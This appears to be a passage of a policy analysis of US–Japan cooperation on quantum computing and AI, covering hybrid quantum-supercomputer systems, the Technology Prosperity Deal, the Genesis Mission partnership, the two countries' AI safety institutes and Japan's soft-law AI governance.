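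Half of the quantum computers in their Japanese list come from American companies, however, and the commentary doesn't discuss what this means for the rivalry. When RIKEN buys a machine from IBM or Quantinuum to build a hybrid system, it also becomes a customer of an American company. Tomoshige and Singerman acknowledge that most of the companies in a large Pentagon quantum programme still depend on private investors, foreign governments' purchases and a few private customers. Japan's purchases therefore help to pay for the American lead in quantum hardware. The arrangement still has a disadvantage for the United States, because the engineers who learn to run the combined system are in Japan, and Tomoshige and Sharma expect the first countries with working systems to have an advantage in skills.

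In the companion piece on national assets, published a week later, Tomoshige and Singerman say the United States should work with allies to strengthen its own leadership. They point to the defence authorisation act for 2026, which lets the Pentagon do joint research on quantum and other emerging technologies with partner countries, and they list Japan as a possible partner. In the September commentary, Tomoshige calls for more "domestic and allied capacity" in lasers, precision optics and cooling equipment, without naming Japan. Expanding allied capacity would suit Japan's pursuit of strategic indispensability, because Japan has strong optics companies.

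Companies are already cooperating in this way. Hsiao (2026) reports in *Hitachi selected for Japan quantum computing project with Intel collaboration* that Intel will contribute its knowledge of chip manufacturing to a project backed by the Japanese government.

### The recommendations

Tomoshige and Sharma first want federal money for testbeds, shared facilities where researchers and companies can try out hybrid systems. They also want financial support for quantum companies whose technology fits national priorities. In the piece on government demand, Tomoshige and Singerman add that the Department of Energy should promise to buy computing time on machines before anyone has built them and back several types of quantum computer at once.

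Tomoshige and Sharma's most detailed proposal concerns software. A hybrid system needs a program that decides which tasks go to which machine, queues them and combines the results. They recommend building this software in layers, so that developers can improve one layer without redesigning the rest, and making it open source, so that researchers can test the same algorithm on different hardware. One of their examples is a Japanese set of tools from Fujitsu, the University of Osaka and two software companies. American laboratories can benefit from such tools without any agreement between governments.

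Common standards are harder because fixing them too early may lock in poor designs, while waiting too long will leave each system needing its own software. Tomoshige and Sharma ask for close coordination but don't say who should decide. The German Marshall Fund (2026) notes that the United States, Europe and Japan are each using standards to gain influence, and urges democratic allies to align theirs. Japan would be an obvious partner because it already runs machines from several American suppliers.

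They also want people trained in both kinds of computer. Given how uncertain the technology is, this may be the safest investment, because trained people and good software should outlast any particular machine. Testbeds, by contrast, quickly become obsolete and need continual funding, as Tomoshige and Singerman warn. Tomoshige and Sharma concede that quantum computers have shown no clear advantage in real applications outside narrow laboratory work, and that commercial use could be a decade or more away. They argue that this uncertainty "strengthens rather than diminishes" the case for investing now, as a hedge. That is a reasonable argument for a modest programme, but they give no total cost, and a hedge can be too expensive.

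### The role of AI

The March commentary with Sharma doesn't mention AI. Nvidia's *Accelerating Science*, by contrast, urges Congress to renew the National Quantum Initiative and to have the new law support combining AI with quantum processors. Nvidia makes most of the chips used for AI and would profit from that, but the idea isn't only commercial, since RIKEN also plans to use Reimei for research that combines quantum computing, AI and supercomputing.

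Elsewhere Tomoshige uses AI mostly as a comparison with quantum computing. The September commentary warns that AI data centres grew faster than the electricity supply and that quantum computing could face similar shortages of helium-3, lasers or vacuum equipment. In March, Tomoshige and Singerman wrote that excessive expectations, such as artificial general intelligence within one or two years, had faded. That remark has not held up well, since in November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown.

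### The Tokyo Statement and the 2025 symposium

The two governments have had an agreement on quantum research, *The Tokyo Statement on Quantum Cooperation*, since 19 December 2019. The statement, which Japan's Cabinet Office publishes, covers quantum computers, networks and sensors. It calls for joint workshops, exchanges of researchers, and the sharing of methods, infrastructure and data "when appropriate". The governments only "intend" to do these things, and the statement provides no funding, deadlines or named projects. According to Nextgov's *U.S., Japan Sign International Statement on Quantum Cooperation* (2019), the signatories were the acting deputy chief of mission at the US Embassy and a Japanese director-general for science policy, fairly junior officials for an agreement that the US government called a landmark.

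IBM announced in the same week that it would take a quantum computer to Japan. Much of the practical cooperation since then has also come through companies, though official contacts continue. JETRO, Japan's trade promotion agency, lists an October 2025 memorandum with the United States that covers quantum technology along with AI, fusion and space.

Tomoshige's program held its symposium in Tokyo that same month, on 30 October. CSIS lists it under 29 October because it began at 9:30 a.m. in Japan, when it was still the previous evening in Washington. Keio University's *Keio J-PEAKS Monthly Update* (2025) confirms that the university's Quantum Computing Center co-hosted the event. The half-day event was about the partnerships and investment behind Japan's quantum industry, according to ThreatBeat's *Japan's quantum ecosystem*, and the organisers worked with the Cabinet Office, the industry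 alliance Q-STAR and a research centre on quantum AI.

Tomoshige's part in the event remains unconfirmed, and no findings from it seem to have been published. *The Quantum Opportunity*, CSIS's list of the program's quantum work up to March 2026, includes the symposium but no report on it, and the commentary with Sharma doesn't mention the symposium.

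## What the two governments have agreed on AI

The United States and Japan have made three main agreements on AI since 2024. Companies pay for the first, a pair of university partnerships. The second, the Technology Prosperity Deal of 2025, is much broader but provides no money and has no legal force. Only the third, on AI for science, comes with large public budgets, and those still depend on future votes. Tomoshige's known publications don't cover any of the three, so the links below to Tomoshige's arguments are inferences.

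### The 2024 summit

In April 2024, during Prime Minister Kishida's state visit to Washington, ministers announced two research partnerships, one between the University of Washington and the University of Tsukuba and the other between Carnegie Mellon University and Keio University. The $110 million in funding is private and comes from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Arm, SoftBank Group and nine Japanese companies, according to the U.S. Embassy, Tokyo's *The United States and Japan Announce Two New University-Corporate AI Partnerships* (2024).

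Universities carry out the work. The University of Washington and the University of Tsukuba combine AI research with training for nearby technology companies. Carnegie Mellon and Keio have a list of research themes that includes robots, life sciences and models that handle several languages and media. A year earlier, in 2023, IBM, Google and Micron had put $210 million into similar partnerships on quantum computing and chips. Corporate funding costs taxpayers little, but it probably also gives the governments little control over what the sponsors fund or for how long.

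The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *FACT SHEET* (2024) describes the summit's results as "political understandings". They also included two arrangements between public bodies. The US Department of Energy and Japan's education and science ministry agreed to work together on supercomputing and AI, and Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago signed a memorandum with RIKEN on AI for science. Neither had a headline funding figure, but they may have mattered more than the university funding because the same institutions are behind the 2026 agreements.

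### The Technology Prosperity Deal

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, and Kimi Onoda, Japan's science minister, signed the US–Japan Technology Prosperity Deal in Tokyo on 28 October 2025. According to the White House's *The United States Signs Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and Korea* (2025), the deal will advance American interests through coordinated AI exports.

In the *Memorandum of Cooperation Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* (2025), the governments say they intend to promote exports of the "full stack" of American and Japanese AI, from chips to models and applications. They also intend to enforce and strengthen their controls on sensitive technology. Research funders such as the US National Science Foundation and the Japan Science and Technology Agency would support joint projects. The memorandum also covers quantum technology, telecommunications, medicines,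 fusion and space.

The memorandum is not legally binding and commits neither government to spend anything. Either government can end it, and if the two can't agree on a date, it ends 180 days after written notice. McKenzie (2025), a science policy reporter at the American Institute of Physics, notes that the Japanese and Korean deals closely resemble one the United States had signed with Britain a month earlier. Much of the text may therefore come from an American template, although the passages on a Japanese fusion facility and on undersea cables clearly don't.

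The passages on supply chains are the most closely related to Tomoshige's 2022 survey of chip policy, though this connection is an inference. Exports of American AI hardware support Japan's aim of being indispensable to other countries, because the chips inside need Japanese materials and machines. Tighter technology controls can undermine that aim by closing the Chinese market to Japanese suppliers.

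On 15 November 2026 the US State Department released a declaration by Japan, the United States, Britain and seven other countries on protecting the technology and infrastructure behind AI supply chains. Jiji Press reported in *Japan, U.S., Britain, Others to Boost AI Supply Chain Security* (2026) that the countries had China in mind and feared that transfers of key technology could give hostile states a military advantage. The declaration brings AI and more countries into the kind of cooperation that began in 2022 with the Basic Principles on Semiconductor Cooperation.

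### The Genesis Mission partnership

The Genesis Mission is an American programme to speed up scientific research with AI and advanced computing. President Trump started it by executive order in November 2025, and the Department of Energy runs it. Its goal is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade.

Japan became the Genesis Mission's first foreign partner on 4 June 2026. The U.S. Department of Energy and Japan's education and science ministry plan to invest $500 million each over five years, "subject to the availability of future appropriations", according to the department's *United States and Japan Announce Historic $1 Billion Partnership* (2026). Later budgets could therefore cut the sum, which also includes more than new cash. Darío Gil, the official in charge of the mission, said it reflects the computing, data, facilities and expertise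 that each side brings, according to FedScoop's *US, Japan enter $1B strategic partnership to fuel Genesis Mission efforts* (2026).

Eleven joint teams from twelve American national laboratories, one other Energy Department facility and twelve Japanese institutions will do the work. Each team takes on one of the 26 scientific challenges that the department has set. An early group of projects will develop autonomous laboratories, where AI helps plan experiments and robots carry them out. Another will improve particle accelerators. The teams will be able to use the department's supercomputers and Japan's Fugaku.

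When the two governments signed the statement, they had not yet settled how to handle and share important data, the hardest practical question. Yasuyoshi Kakita, a Japanese vice-minister, said they were still discussing it. The statement gives visiting researchers the same permissions as domestic ones, but that may not help a team that wants to train a model on data that one country won't release.

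Even so, this is much more concrete than the Tokyo Statement of 2019. The two sides also prepared it in steps. The department and the Japanese ministry signed a statement of intent in January 2026, and a summit in March produced a memorandum between Argonne, RIKEN, Fujitsu and Nvidia on new computing architectures. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) lists the memorandum.

Two of Tomoshige's arguments seem relevant here, though this is again an inference. The first is about sharing research costs. Tomoshige saw a danger that the partners in Japan's joint chip projects would grow too alike to adapt. That danger looks small for Genesis, because public laboratories and universities will do most of the research, and much of it is far from any product.

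The second is about computing. Three months after Tomoshige and Sharma described Japan mainly as a rival in a CSIS commentary, the two governments agreed to share supercomputers and work together on quantum information science. American researchers might now gain experience on Japan's hybrid systems while the United States builds more of its own. This is uncertain because the announcement mentions Fugaku but not the quantum computers connected to it.

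Japan would also remain a customer. In the 2024 fact sheet, the governments listed RIKEN's five-year use of a Quantinuum computer as $50 million of American exports.

### The AI safety institutes

Tomoshige has no known published view on safety testing or AI regulation, and the arguments from here on are other people's.

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests AI systems and develops methods and standards for doing so. Japan set up its institute, J-AISI, in February 2024. Twelve ministries and agencies and five technical organisations take part in it (J-AISI, 2026). Its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

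At the 2024 summit the governments said they would support each other's institutes and work towards compatible standards and tests. They were also working on a "crosswalk", a document that matches Japan's guidelines for companies with NIST's framework for managing AI risks, so that a company following one can see what the other would add.

The 2025 deal changed the purpose of the partnership, which the governments now want to refocus "towards a shared mission to promote AI innovation". The institutes are to work on measurement, industry standards and a better understanding of advanced models to get more people to use AI. In the AI part of the memorandum, the word "safety" appears only in the Japanese institute's name. The daily work may have changed less than the language, since promoting AI and addressing its risks both require reliable ways to measure what a model can do.

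Most of the work on record takes place in a ten-member network that the United States launched and Britain now coordinates. It first met in November 2024. A year later its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". They run joint tests, including one in 2025 on how to evaluate models in different languages. This work is useful to Japan because a model's safeguards may work less well in Japanese than in English.

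There is little sign of bilateral work between the two institutes. J-AISI's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025*, published in March 2026, lists the United States among eleven countries and organisations with which the institute exchanged views, but lists no joint project with CAISI. J-AISI's small size may be part of the reason. It had about 30 staff, compared with about 60 at CAISI and 200 at the British institute. The Japanese cabinet wants to double J-AISI's staff, but specialists are scarce and civil service pay rules make it hard to attract them. J-AISI was also only starting to build the facilities it needs to test other developers' models independently.

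J-AISI has also signed memoranda directly with American companies: one with Anthropic on 29 October 2025, the day after the Technology Prosperity Deal, and one with OpenAI in May 2026. Under the OpenAI memorandum, the two organisations will exchange views on safety evaluation, benchmarks and cybersecurity and explore further cooperation, according to J-AISI's *米OpenAI社とMOCを締結しました* (2026).

Britain has a stronger arrangement, which gives it early access to the latest American models for safety testing. Its AI minister had to confirm in October 2026 that this access would continue, after reports that the White House had restricted it (Japan Today's *UK retains early access to test latest US AI models*). If those reports were right, J-AISI would need Washington's consent for similar access, as well as good relations with the companies.

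Japan's government has become more worried about advanced AI. A draft revision of its national AI plan in June 2026 called for more cooperation with foreign agencies and developers against misuse, according to the Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*. The draft pointed to cyberattacks using models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos. In November, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told a French-hosted meeting that AI raised new security problems, including loss of control, and that Japan hoped to host an AI summit soon, Jiji Press reported in *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026). But she did not sign the meeting's closing document, according to Ziegler (2026) in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu*.

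### Japan's rules for AI

Japan relies mostly on soft law, meaning guidelines and voluntary commitments that carry no legal penalty. The main text is the AI Guidelines for Business, which two ministries published in April 2024 and have updated several times since.

In February 2024 a team from the ruling party outlined a stricter bill, which would have required developers of advanced AI to notify the government and report to it. Ichikawa thinks the party mainly wanted to avoid criticism for having inadequate laws if advanced AI caused trouble somewhere in the world. The AI Promotion Act, which the Diet passed in May 2025, left these requirements out.

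Hiroki Habuka's CSIS paper *Japan's Agile AI Governance in Action* explains how the act works. A headquarters under the prime minister draws up a national AI plan. The government then supports research, data centres and training, and issues guidelines. It also investigates cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, and uses what it learns to advise companies or revise the rules. Companies have a duty to cooperate but cannot be fined for failing to. They can still be penalised if their use of AI breaks existing laws, such as those on privacy or copyright.

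Yoshinaga (2025), in *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance*, argues that Japanese companies follow non-binding guidelines because they fear a damaged reputation more than a fine, and because they expect to lose government support or face stricter rules if they don't comply. Large companies also help to write the guidelines. This explanation is believable for big Japanese firms, but Yoshinaga gives no figures on compliance. Ichikawa, who also thinks soft law may suit Japan, concedes that guidelines often don't reach small companies and that malicious users will disregard them. Yoshinaga's argument is weakest for foreign developers, who have less of a reputation to protect in Japan. Yoshinaga replies that they could face restrictions on their business or closer supervision.

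Japan took the same approach abroad in 2023, when it chaired the G7, the group of seven large democracies. It launched the Hiroshima AI Process, which by December had produced guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The process's wider Friends Group had 58 member countries and regions by October 2025. Habuka suggests that Japan could use the process's reporting framework when it investigates advanced models under the new act.

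The United States belongs to the G7, and at the 2024 summit it promised to help win more support for the process. The 2025 memorandum doesn't mention the process.

### American federal policy

The Trump administration repealed President Biden's executive order on AI and in July 2025 issued an AI Action Plan, which makes technological dominance a national security goal and calls for removing regulations that hinder it. The administration has since moved some way towards testing. On 3 August 2026 the White House said it had finalised a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models, but it hadn't disclosed the document, the tests or a starting date (Wang 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*).

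The two countries therefore regulate AI in similar ways, relying on existing laws for particular fields, such as medicine and finance, and on voluntary measures for the most advanced models. Habuka thinks they mainly differ in what they want from other countries. The American plan calls for NIST to delete references to diversity and climate change from its risk framework, and for the government to buy only AI that pursues "objective truth". In Habuka's view, the United States wants to export these values along with its technology, while Japan wants countries with different values to have rules that work together.

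This contrast fits the two national strategies better than it fits their joint agreement. In the 2025 memorandum, the governments plan to export both countries' AI and to harmonise their practices "to encourage interoperability", which is Japan's usual term. The American plan could still cause a problem for Japan, because changes to NIST's framework could make parts of Japan's crosswalk to it out of date.

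### What Ichikawa and Habuka recommend

Ichikawa's first recommendation, made before the Technology Prosperity Deal, is that the Japanese government learn more about AI. Most officials stay in the civil service for life, and few outside two ministries understand the technology. J-AISI's trouble recruiting supports this advice.

The second recommendation is for Japan to mediate between the United States and the European Union, and between rich countries and developing ones such as India. Finally, Ichikawa wants the two governments to agree on where AI and its governance are heading, what the G7 should do, and how to respond to China's courting of developing countries. The 2025 deal gives them a common position on promoting innovation, but it doesn't address the last two points. Both governments would also have to want Japan as a mediator, and Ichikawa gives more reasons why Japan suits the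 role than evidence that others would accept it.

Habuka advises Japan to help make different countries' rules compatible through the Hiroshima reporting framework, the network of institutes and international standards. At home, Habuka says, Japan should settle how good an AI system has to be before it can replace a person. By May 2025 the government had revised 7,983 of 8,162 rules that required human work such as inspecting something by eye. A company may now use AI for such an inspection, but it doesn't know which systems are acceptable or who is liable if one misses a fault. Habuka wants the government to define the level of risk that each law allows and then develop tests for it.

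This may be the most promising task for the two institutes. The 2025 deal already calls for them to study AI in particular industries, and J-AISI has working groups on healthcare and robotics. The institutes would also find it easier to agree on a test for an inspection robot than on what AI should be allowed to say.
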